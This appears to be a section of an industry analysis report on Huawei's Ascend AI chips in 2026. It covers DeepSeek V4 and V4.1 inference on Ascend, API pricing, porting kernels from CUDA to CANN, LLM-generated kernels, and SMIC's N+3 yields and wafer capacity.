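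V4 suits Nvidia's large linked systems just as well. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested V4-Pro on Nvidia and AMD hardware for SemiAnalysis, and Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 NVL72 did best. Chinese companies also didn't need new chips to run V4. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) covers how to serve the model on Nvidia's H20s, which LMSYS says are still widely deployed.

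### Running, tuning and training on Ascend

V4 runs on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek tuned at least part of it for them before the release. However, DeepSeek probably didn't train V4 on Ascend.

The evidence that V4 runs on Ascend is strong. Reuters reported that Huawei said at the release that it had adapted its entire line of large Ascend machines for V4 inference. Shan and colleagues write that Huawei chips have handled part of the traffic on DeepSeek's paid service since the first day. They found that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supported V4 properly at launch, while AMD's software produced one or two tokens per user per second. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only CUDA worked on the first day.

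This kind of head start can be brief. AMD's engineers made V4-Pro run more than 100 times as fast within about a month. But Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud started selling V4 the day it came out, so they needed chips that could already run it.

There is also good evidence that DeepSeek tuned V4 for Ascend in advance, though not for Ascend alone. Reuters described V4 as optimised specifically for Huawei's chips, while Shan and colleagues say more cautiously that DeepSeek designed it "in part" for inference on Ascend. The tests in *DeepSeek-V4* support the more cautious description, since DeepSeek tried its method for spreading experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. However, it at first published only the CUDA program, and its English release note didn't mention Ascend.

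The evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips is weak. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of training tokens, the batch sizes and the learning rates but doesn't name the chips. It describes much of the training software in Nvidia's terms, such as the "stream multiprocessors" that make up an Nvidia processor. The training software also uses FP8, which the 910C doesn't directly support. The 950 does, but Huawei sent the first samples to customers in January 2026, which left little time to train V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens before April.

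DeepSeek had reportedly tried and failed to train an earlier model on Ascend. According to a timeline on a personal blog (manishklach, 2026), the company returned to Nvidia's chips after a "Huawei experiment", which is listed under V3.2, released in September 2025. A personal blog is a weak source for such an event. If the account is right, the failure involved the 910 series, so it is little evidence of whether the 950DT can train a model.

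DeepSeek's later plans suggest that it still relied on Nvidia for training in 2026. Its chief executive was waiting for Huawei to deliver training chips in the fourth quarter. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei's hardware and software only in 2027 or 2028. They argue that the two companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere.

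### The promised price cut

DeepSeek linked the price of V4-Pro to Huawei's production. At launch, it charged 24 yuan ($3.48) per million output tokens for V4-Pro and 2 yuan for V4-Flash. V4-Pro uses fewer than four times as many weights per token, so the extra computation doesn't explain a price 12 times as high. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much V4-Pro traffic it could serve, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek-V4 Unveiled*. DeepSeek said the price could fall significantly in the second half of 2026, once Huawei's Ascend 950 machines "ship at scale".

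That statement was useful publicity for Huawei because V4-Pro customers learned from it that cheaper access depended on Ascend chips, and cloud companies learned that a large model developer was planning around those chips. V4-Pro was already inexpensive by international standards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for the same amount of output.

Prices then moved in ways that had little visible connection to Huawei's deliveries:

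| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4-Pro | 24 yuan, soon cut to 6 yuan as a promotion |
| 23 May | V4-Pro | 6 yuan, made permanent |
| Mid-August | V4-Pro, official release | 27 yuan at peak hours, 13.5 yuan off-peak |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | $1.20 (about 8 yuan) at peak hours, $0.60 off-peak |

DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Ascend chips was the reason it made the 75% discount permanent in May, according to Geo News (2026). Supply probably wasn't the reason, because Huawei didn't expect full-scale shipments of the 950PR until the second half of the year.

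DeepSeek raised its prices in August, when the promised reduction might have arrived. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) reports that the largest increase was for cached input, meaning text the service has already processed and stored. Output at peak hours became 4.5 times as expensive. The new off-peak discount encouraged customers to move work to quieter hours, which suggests that DeepSeek was still short of computing power.

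The September price cut came with a new model, V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) credited the lower price to this more efficient design. On 14 September it also began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, which it will do until it releases V4.1-Pro. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* notes that DeepSeek gave no date for that release.

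DeepSeek's prices therefore suggest that computing power remained scarce through the summer, but they are a poor measure of how many Ascends Huawei delivered. Continued scarcity fits Xu's remark in September that there were still few 950PRs on the market.

### How much demand V4 added

In the simplest account, DeepSeek released V4 and Chinese companies rushed to buy the chips that ran it. Reuters said the release had "turbocharged" demand. Alibaba Cloud offered both versions of the model at DeepSeek's own rates, and every new user added queries for chips to process.

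The dates don't fit that account very well. The forecast rested on orders Huawei had already received, so orders prompted by the release could count towards it only if they arrived within a week. Many of the requests that followed the release had probably not become orders by then.

Anticipation of V4 mattered more. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed their bulk orders to prepare for the release. Large buyers knew that the model was coming and would run on the 950PR. They had good reason to order early, since waiting for the launch would have meant a longer queue.

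Even so, V4 can't have created all the demand behind those orders. ByteDance was reportedly planning large Ascend purchases months earlier, and Nvidia's H200 was unavailable regardless of V4.

The size of the orders also suggests that buyers want the chips for more than V4. In September, DeepSeek invited companies to get in touch if they were planning a "large-scale deployment" of V4.1-Flash, with 2,000 processors and a storage cluster. An order for 200,000 950PRs, at the low end of the reported hundreds of thousands, would equip 100 deployments of that size. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may each need many such deployments, but they also have their own models to run.

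Accelerators also stay in use for years, while DeepSeek stopped serving V4-Pro less than five months after launching it. The cloud companies can keep offering V4-Pro because its weights are public, but they must have expected to use their 950PRs for other models too.

V4 most clearly added to demand by attracting new kinds of buyers, such as the AI chip rental firms that tried to order the 950PR after the model's release. Those firms depend on what their customers want to run, so an open model with Ascend support from the first day would matter a great deal to them.

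Chips take so long to make that new buyers could do little to increase the number Huawei sold in 2026, but they could raise the price. Bulk orders before V4's release had already raised it by 20%. V4 probably caused only part of that increase, since the buyers were already short of chips and would likely have placed most of those orders without it, perhaps later and at a lower price.

### V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT

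By December 2026 DeepSeek was running V4.1 Flash for its own customers on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek said the system was handling substantial live traffic when it released the code it uses to run the model on Ascend. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), the chip was the 950DT, and a person close to DeepSeek said that working with Ascend and other Chinese chips had been a company priority that year.

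"Substantial" could mean a tenth of DeepSeek's traffic or most of it, and no figure for the share appears to be public. DeepSeek has published measurements from two hours of operation. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at roughly 138 tokens a second. The wait was short partly because the service had already processed and stored most of the input, so this measurement doesn't show how fast the chips would process 98,000 new tokens.

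The 950DT still did less work per chip than its competition. *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese investor news site 中财网, says that under light use the 950DT generated a single answer at 94% of the speed of an unnamed competing chip. Under heavier use, it managed 33% of the competitor's throughput in prefill and 42% in decode. An individual user might hardly notice the difference, but an operator would need two to three times as many 950DTs to handle the same traffic.

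DeepSeek's income per chip shows why an operator might buy Ascend chips anyway. According to 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), a 950DT brought in 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318.1 yuan for a chip on the comparison platform. The item presents the lower figure as a cost advantage, but it means that DeepSeek sold less output per Ascend chip. Still, if a 950DT cost $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would bring in that much in about seven weeks of continuous work at that rate. Servers, electricity and idle hours would lengthen the payback considerably, but even a much slower payback would justify the purchase for a company that can't get enough Nvidia chips.

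## Moving software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN

DeepSeek could serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT because its engineers had rewritten, for Huawei's chip, the small programs that perform most of a model's computation. Few companies have engineers who can do this, and poor software was one reason ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had avoided the 910C. The effort of moving from CUDA to CANN affects how many customers Huawei can win and how easily those customers could go back to Nvidia.

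### The layers between a model and a chip

Developers usually write a model in a framework, most often PyTorch, as a series of operations such as matrix multiplication. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Libraries contain kernels for common operations, and developers write their own for new ones. A compiler turns each kernel into machine instructions. The runtime allocates memory and launches the kernels, and the driver passes the work to the hardware.

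In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which covers all the software below the framework. Huawei followed with CANN in 2018. *Ascend to Science* (2026), which tests Ascend chips on scientific computing, compares CANN's role to that of the CUDA Toolkit.

| Layer | Nvidia | Ascend | What a move involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Small changes to the code |
| Serving program | vLLM | vLLM with the vLLM-Ascend plugin | Checking which features work |
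| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Changing library and retuning |
| Kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | Rewriting any that CANN lacks |
| Compiler | NVCC | BiSheng | Recompiling |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA | CANN | Installing Huawei's versions |

PyTorch code is fairly easy to move to CANN. The add-on torch_npu matches PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). If CANN has a kernel for every operation in a model, a developer may have to change little more than the device name. Zuo and colleagues write that Huawei also offers tools for migrating CUDA code and supports models saved in ONNX, a format that many frameworks share.

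Serving programs cause more trouble. The open-source program vLLM, which runs a model for many users at once, works on Ascend through a plugin that replaces large parts of the original code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes the plugin as a separate, rapidly changing codebase that supports only some of the CUDA version's features, with the supported set varying from release to release. A company that upgrades vLLM may therefore lose a feature it relied on.

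Shan and colleagues found that nearly all of AMD's hundredfold speed-up of V4-Pro came from replacing PyTorch's generic routines with kernels written for the chip. Some kernels also work only with certain models. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, failed on V4-Pro at first because one kernel could only handle tokens represented by 4,096 numbers, and V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang instead, which both worked on the first day. Part of CUDA's advantage is that it has several serving programs that many people have already tested.

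Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers. Outsiders can now find and fix bugs without waiting for Huawei, whereas most of CUDA remains closed-source. Huawei also maintains a version of Triton, a language for writing kernels in Python, that generates code for Ascend chips.

### Attention on an Nvidia chip and on an Ascend

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The model compares a list of numbers for the new token, the query *q*, with a list for each earlier token, the key *k*. Each comparison gives a score, *s* = *q·k*/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists. The kernel then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1. If two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The kernel uses these weights to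 average a third set of lists, the values.

A long prompt produces too many scores to keep in the memory next to the processor. Modern kernels use a method called FlashAttention, which works through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps a running result. The kernel subtracts the highest score so far, *m*, from every score to keep the numbers small. When a new block contains a higher score, *m′*, the kernel multiplies the running result by *e* to the power of *m* − *m′*.

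The model's weights, the formula and the method of working in blocks can be reused on an Ascend, but the instructions that carry out the computation on an Nvidia chip cannot.

The programmer writes instructions for one thread, and an Nvidia chip runs thousands of threads at once in groups of 32, called warps. Units called tensor cores multiply the matrices, while the threads compute the exponentials and the running result. Warps that work on the same block share a small, fast memory.

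An Ascend chip divides the attention calculation between separate units. Each AI core typically has one matrix unit and two vector units, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend. The matrix unit computes the scores, and the vector units turn them into weights. The matrix unit then multiplies the weights by the values, and the vector units rescale the running result. Each kind of unit can run its own code, so the programmer has to coordinate the transfer of work between them.

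The programmer also has to cut the data into tiles that fit the chip's small buffer. One tile loads while the chip computes on another, and the code needs explicit barriers so that no unit starts before its data arrives. *AgenticCANN* (2026) contrasts this with CUDA, where much of the division follows from how the programmer groups threads, though the fastest attention kernels for Nvidia need a lot of hand tuning too. Huawei's Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANNBot-CAKE* that an Ascend operation also consists of two programs. One runs on the host computer and decides how to divide the data, and the other runs on the chip and does the computing.

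Developers have to divide and schedule each new kind of attention for Ascend all over again, according to *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), also from Huawei. V4's attention, for example, reads only selected earlier tokens, so the software has to assign work to the cores at run time. Nvidia's users typically do that planning on the host computer. Huawei moved it to a small general-purpose processor on the Ascend itself, which avoids the delay of going back to the host.

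Engineers who know the chip can find shortcuts that someone translating CUDA line by line would be unlikely to see. *AMLA* (2025), probably by Huawei staff, uses integer additions instead of multiplications to rescale the running result. A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number partly as a power of two, so adding 1 to the exponent doubles the number. The resulting kernel reached 614 trillion operations a second on an Ascend 910, or 86.8% of the chip's peak.

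### What "CUDA compatible" means on the 950

Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a long block of neighbouring numbers. This works well for adding two lists, but it is awkward when each result depends on a number stored somewhere different, because the program first has to collect the scattered numbers into a block. In CUDA, each thread can fetch its own number.

The Ascend 950 keeps the old method and adds hardware for threads. Pan and colleagues write that each vector core can run up to 2,048 threads in warps of 32, the same warp size as Nvidia's. Threads in a warp can exchange values directly, and threads can safely update the same place in memory. The line of code that starts a kernel also looks like CUDA's, specifying the number of blocks, the number of threads, an amount of on-chip memory and a queue.

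CANN Next, Huawei's software for moving from CUDA, gives programmers close equivalents of CUDA's features but doesn't translate CUDA programs, according to *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers* (Zuhair). "CUDA compatible" therefore means that a CUDA programmer will recognise the concepts and can reuse the structure of many simple kernels. Programs compiled for Nvidia chips and Nvidia's own libraries won't run on an Ascend. Source code needs at least recompiling, and block sizes and thread counts need retuning.

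The new hardware leaves the largest part of the work unchanged. The threads run on the vector cores, and programmers control the matrix unit with the same basic instructions as on the older 910B. They would still need to reorganise a CUDA attention kernel that relies on tensor cores to suit the separate matrix unit. A kernel made up only of threads also can't call the functions that Ascend C uses to move data in bulk. Programmers can combine the two styles, using threads to fetch scattered data and block instructions to do the arithmetic, but passing data between them takes time.

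Pan and colleagues' code generator uses threads only for irregular operations such as lookups, histograms and picking the highest-ranked items from a list. These operations matter a great deal in recommendation systems, one of the two jobs Huawei designed the 950PR for, and in selecting the tokens that V4's attention processes. They make up little of the arithmetic in a language model. The compatibility that customers praised in March probably made the 950PR easier to adopt, but not a drop-in replacement for an Nvidia chip.

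### DeepSeek's published tools

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend support for six of its software tools, which Shan and Patel list:

- TileLang, a language in which programmers describe an operation tile by tile and leave more of the detail to a compiler
- DeepGEMM, for multiplying matrices
- FlashMLA, for attention
- DeepEP, for sending tokens between the chips that hold a model's experts
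- TileKernels and DeepSelect, two further collections of kernels

Each matches a tool that DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the framework behind its own services, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The code that runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend followed on 1 December, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The code prepares the next batch of work while the chip is computing the current one, so the chip spends less time waiting for the host.

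A company that downloads this code doesn't get DeepSeek's whole service. Zhong Xinlong of China's CCID research institute told 科技日报 (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that DeepSeek had not yet published all the parts for storing processed text across machines, dividing prefill and decode between chips, and balancing traffic.

The storage system is especially valuable because it lets DeepSeek reuse text it has already processed. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's service had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input it received. Each 950DT could process about 26,000 new tokens a second in prefill, or 930,000 counting stored ones. Without any stored text, the same requests would take about 36 times as much prefill work. Other companies can build or borrow a storage system, but they probably won't match DeepSeek's figures with the published code alone.

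### How much of the chip's speed the software reaches

A high peak speed is of little use if the software leaves the chip idle. FlashMLA allows an unusually direct comparison because DeepSeek wrote it for both the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. 赵 gives the speeds, in trillions of operations a second, and the shares of peak that DeepSeek reached on Ascend after an update in late November. The B200's shares are based on Nvidia's rated peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits.

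| Stage | Ascend 950 | Share of its peak | B200 | Share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 425 | 98.5% | 1,350 | 60% |
| Decode | 372 | 86.1% | 1,024 | 46% |

Both Ascend percentages imply a peak of about 432 trillion operations per second, close to Huawei's 16-bit figure for the 950 with 28 matrix cores. DeepSeek's kernel uses nearly all of the Ascend's peak speed and only about half of the B200's, but it still runs roughly three times as fast on the B200. A slower matrix unit is easier to keep busy because it needs data less quickly. The result shows that CANN doesn't prevent a skilled team from reaching nearly the chip's full speed, and that better software can make this particular operation only slightly faster on the Ascend.

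The 950DT also fell well short of the unnamed rival in DeepSeek's comparison of a whole service, which contains many more operations. The rival's median wait for the first token was 205 milliseconds, about a quarter shorter than the 950DT's, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026). 赵 infers that the rival is a B200 or the related GB200, because those are the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek's code supports.

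*硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributor's article in 钛媒体, credits software with narrowing the gap between Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B200. It puts the 950DT at 17.9% of the B200's computing power but 36.9% of its measured output. That explanation works for prefill, where computing speed usually sets the limit, but not for decode. In decode, the 950DT has half the B200's memory bandwidth and produced 42% of its output, slightly less than the hardware alone would suggest.

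Even the prefill comparison is inexact. DeepSeek measured the Ascend in its own live service but took the B200's numbers from public benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). DeepSeek might get better performance from a B200 than those benchmarks show.

Evidence on training is much thinner, and most of it comes from Huawei. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of the chips' peak speed. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, which may not have been made by Huawei. Cunningham examines the plausibility of Meituan's claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

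DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Ascend failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. Training requires more from software than inference does. It needs extra kernels to calculate how each weight should change, and thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks. In inference the weights stay fixed, so engineers can tune the code closely to one model and one chip, as DeepSeek did.

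### Can AI write the missing kernels?

Language models could reduce the work of moving software to CANN if they wrote Ascend kernels reliably. Their training data contains far less Ascend C than CUDA, because little Ascend C is public. In the evaluations that Pan and colleagues cite, models given one attempt produced working CUDA kernels 44% to 53% of the time, but working Ascend C kernels at most 2.1% of the time.

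Researchers have improved on this by giving models more help. *AscendCraft* (Ge, 2026) had a model write each kernel in a simplified language and then convert it to Ascend C step by step. Of the kernels it generated, 46.2% ran at least as fast as PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one at a time. *AgenticCANN* gave models expert notes on the hardware and let them revise their attempts. On the older 910B, the share of simple number-by-number operations they could produce rose from 57% to 86%. The success rate was 56% for kernels that fuse several operations into one, which often matter most for speed.

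Pan and colleagues report the best results, which they measured on Huawei's own benchmark. Their system, CAKE, generated kernels for 53 operations on the 950PR. The kernels passed all 1,060 standard tests and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones, and ran a third faster on average than the benchmark's baseline. These numbers combine the best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark, so a user running CAKE once should expect somewhat worse results.

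Correct kernels were not always fast. The benchmark gives up to 50 of its 100 points for speed and the rest for compiling and giving correct answers. On the standard tests, CAKE's kernels earned full marks for correctness and averaged 79.3 points overall, so they earned 29.3 of the 50 points for speed.

A single kernel can take a lot of work. CAKE went through 20 rounds, 36 versions and 1,037 calls to language models to develop one for an operation that had no official kernel to copy. The kernel's running time nearly halved, but it was still 12.6 times the theoretical minimum on average. CAKE had developed it on a 910B2, and the first version sent for official grading failed 12 of 20 tests on a 910C because its two programs laid out the data in memory differently. CAKE repaired the kernel, but the failure shows that moving a kernel between two Ascend chips can break it.

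### How far behind CUDA is CANN?

Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon claimed that leading laboratories need CUDA less than they did two years ago, partly because model design has changed, according to ServerNews. Epoch AI concluded in September that CANN remained years behind. In October, Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed".

Much of this disagreement comes from having different users in mind. DeepSeek invents new kinds of attention and writes its own kernels for them whichever chip it uses, so CUDA's ready-made libraries save it less work. A bank or hospital that wants to run ten different models needs those libraries, along with documentation and engineers who have seen the same errors before. HiSilicon's claim is plausible for users like DeepSeek, at least for inference, but Epoch AI's judgement is more convincing for banks and hospitals. Huawei's own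 researchers support Epoch AI's view. In October, Pan and colleagues still described writing fast Ascend kernels as slow work that depends on experts.

Epoch AI reached its conclusion before DeepSeek released its tools, which give other companies a large amount of tested Ascend code. The release probably shortens the delay for companies that run DeepSeek's models or similar ones. It helps less with training, where nobody outside Huawei has published comparable results.

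The tools came too late to influence the orders behind the $12 billion forecast, but they could affect Huawei's sales from 2027. They may also make those sales less secure. DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Ascends, so a company that builds its service on it could move back to Nvidia fairly easily if it could buy the chips. A customer that had written all its kernels in Ascend C would find it much harder to switch.

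## SMIC's manufacturing capacity as a limit on Ascend output

Huawei had more orders in 2026 than it could fill, so its AI chip revenue depended on how many chips its suppliers could make. SMIC makes the compute dies for the Ascend 950 on a process called N+3, which is slow and leaves many of the larger dies defective. On plausible assumptions, SMIC could have made enough dies for the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei planned to ship, but it could not have made many more at short notice.

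### How SMIC makes the 950's dies

A factory builds chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and the factory etches the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. The most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres.

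A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. The finest wires made with SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026). They cut open a Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone processor in which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* had first identified the process.

SMIC gets from 80 nanometres to 32.5 by multiplying the lines it prints. According to Notebookcheck, the factory prints a coarse pattern and then deposits a thin film over it. When the factory removes the printed lines, the film on their sides remains, so each line becomes two thinner ones. Repeating the step turns each original line into four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins by printing lines 128 nanometres apart and quadrupling them, which puts the fins 32 nanometres apart. Further exposures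 cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Only the finest layers need multiple patterning. The fins and the lowest wires need quadruple patterning, and the next two layers of wires, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need double patterning. The layer above those, at 44 nanometres, is also too fine for a single exposure. Wires in the layers above that are at least 80 nanometres apart, so one exposure is enough.

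Each extra step uses machine time and can introduce a defect. Each extra mask, the plate that carries the pattern, has to line up almost perfectly with what is already on the wafer. TSMC's N6 process has nearly the same transistor density as N+3, at 108 million per square millimetre compared with 113 million. The N6 wires that Ahmad and Wagner examined needed at most double patterning. Nvidia's newest chips use a later TSMC process, which fits 224 million transistors in the same area.

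### Why Huawei chose smaller dies

Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If a single defect ruins a die, the yield, or share of dies that work, is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone processor and an assumed yield of 70%, which works out to about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect rate to larger dies, using a standard approximation for how many fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

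| Die area | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

At this defect rate, Huawei's switch to smaller dies for the 950 gives 3.6 times as many working dies per wafer and about twice as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to improve yield, since it could use TSMC's dies in the 910C but had to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields from SMIC.

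Using two dies helps only because the factory can test them before packaging. If Huawei paired 400 mm² dies without testing, both would work in 12% of cases (0.35 × 0.35), the same yield as a single 800 mm² die. With testing, Huawei can discard the bad dies and pair the good ones.

The drawback is that each chip has less silicon. Ahmad and Wagner found that the basic building blocks of a circuit are 9.5% smaller in each direction on N+3 than on N+2, SMIC's previous process, so about 22% more of them fit in the same area. The 950's two dies can therefore hold as much circuitry as 980 mm² of N+2 silicon, about a quarter less than the 910C's 1,330 mm². This helps explain why the 950PR is slower than the 910C in 16-bit calculations.

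### What the yield might really be

The rate of 0.26 defects is only an illustration, because Epoch AI assumed the 70% yield and its example, the Kirin 9020 phone processor, uses N+2. No measured yield for the 950's dies appears to be public.

Reports of SMIC's yields on other AI chips vary, and all of them concern N+2:

- The Financial Times put the 910C at nearly 40% in February 2025, enough to make the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei was aiming for 60%.
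- The investment bank Mizuho estimated around 30% for the same chip three months later, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).
- Morgan Stanley expected 30% for the 910B at the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.
- Bloomberg reported about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese rivals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

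For a die of 665 mm², a yield of 30% to 40% implies 0.14 to 0.18 defects per square centimetre. If N+3 had the same defect density, 48% to 58% of the 950's dies would work. N+3 may have more defects, because it is newer and uses finer wires. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected the process to face "significant yield challenges", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

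Huawei can also sell some imperfect dies. It switches off some cores on every 950PR, so a die with a defect in one of those cores can still be usable. The formula assumes that any defect makes a die unusable, so it understates how many dies Huawei can use. A usable share of 35% seems reasonable for 2026, but 20% or 50% would not be surprising.

### Wafers for 750,000 chips

Making 750,000 950PRs takes more than the 1.5 million working dies they contain, at two per chip, because some chips fail in packaging, when Huawei joins the dies and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of earlier Ascends survive this step. Industry sources told the Washington think tank CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs did, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If 80% of 950PRs survive, Huawei has to start packaging with nearly 1.9 million working dies.

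The 950PR entered mass production in the spring. If production takes eight months, as JP Morgan estimates, SMIC would have started the wafers for 2026 over about nine months, from August 2025 to April 2026. The last column compares the monthly requirement with 20,000 wafers, the lowest of the capacity estimates discussed below.

| Share of dies that work | Wafers for 750,000 chips | Wafers per month | Share of 20,000 a month |
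|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 131,000 | 14,500 | 73% |
| 20% | 65,000 | 7,300 | 36% |
| 35% | 37,000 | 4,100 | 21% |
| 50% | 26,000 | 2,900 | 15% |

Estimates of advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites two people who put the whole country's output at less than 20,000 wafers a month.

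A UBS estimate supports the lower figure. The bank put China's capacity for all chips at 22/28 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The 7-nanometre lines can be only part of that. SMIC may have produced less than its capacity, but it is unlikely to have left half of its most advanced machines idle during a shortage.

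The 950PR would fit within even the lower estimate at a yield of 20% or more, but Huawei also needs those wafers for its phones. At 321 working processors per wafer, 10 million phones with an N+3 chip would take about 31,000 wafers, almost as many as the 950PRs would at a yield of 35%. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that phone processors made better business sense for SMIC than Ascend dies because large dies have poor yields.

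Forecasts of die production are lower than this calculation suggests. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² each from Chinese factories in 2026, according to *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, 3DTested's repost of a Tom's Hardware article. Each 950 has 800 mm² of compute silicon, so this supply would make 700,000 to 744,000 of them before packaging losses and fewer than 600,000 afterwards. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies for all of Huawei's 2026 chips is only slightly higher.

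Both forecasts date from 2025, before the rush of orders for the 950PR, and SMIC may since have given Huawei more wafers. They are still a reason to doubt Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends, which includes 1.07 million 950-series chips. Epoch AI derived the 950-series figure from the memory Huawei could get, without checking whether SMIC could make the 2.1 million dies those chips require. At a yield of 35%, SMIC would need about 53,000 wafers to make that many dies.

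Patel and colleagues expected memory to replace SMIC as the bottleneck by the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley's estimate, reported by Wccftech, also suggests that SMIC would have enough capacity. It put SMIC's output at 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend. At that rate, and with 35% of dies working, SMIC could make the dies for 750,000 950PRs in a little over five months.

### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

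SMIC did not have to make every Ascend die used in 2026, because Huawei still had some of the dies it had obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis put the total obtained at 2.9 million, while CSIS's government sources put it at more than 2 million. These dies can be used only in the 910B and 910C. TSMC says it stopped making and selling them in October 2024, according to Notebookcheck.

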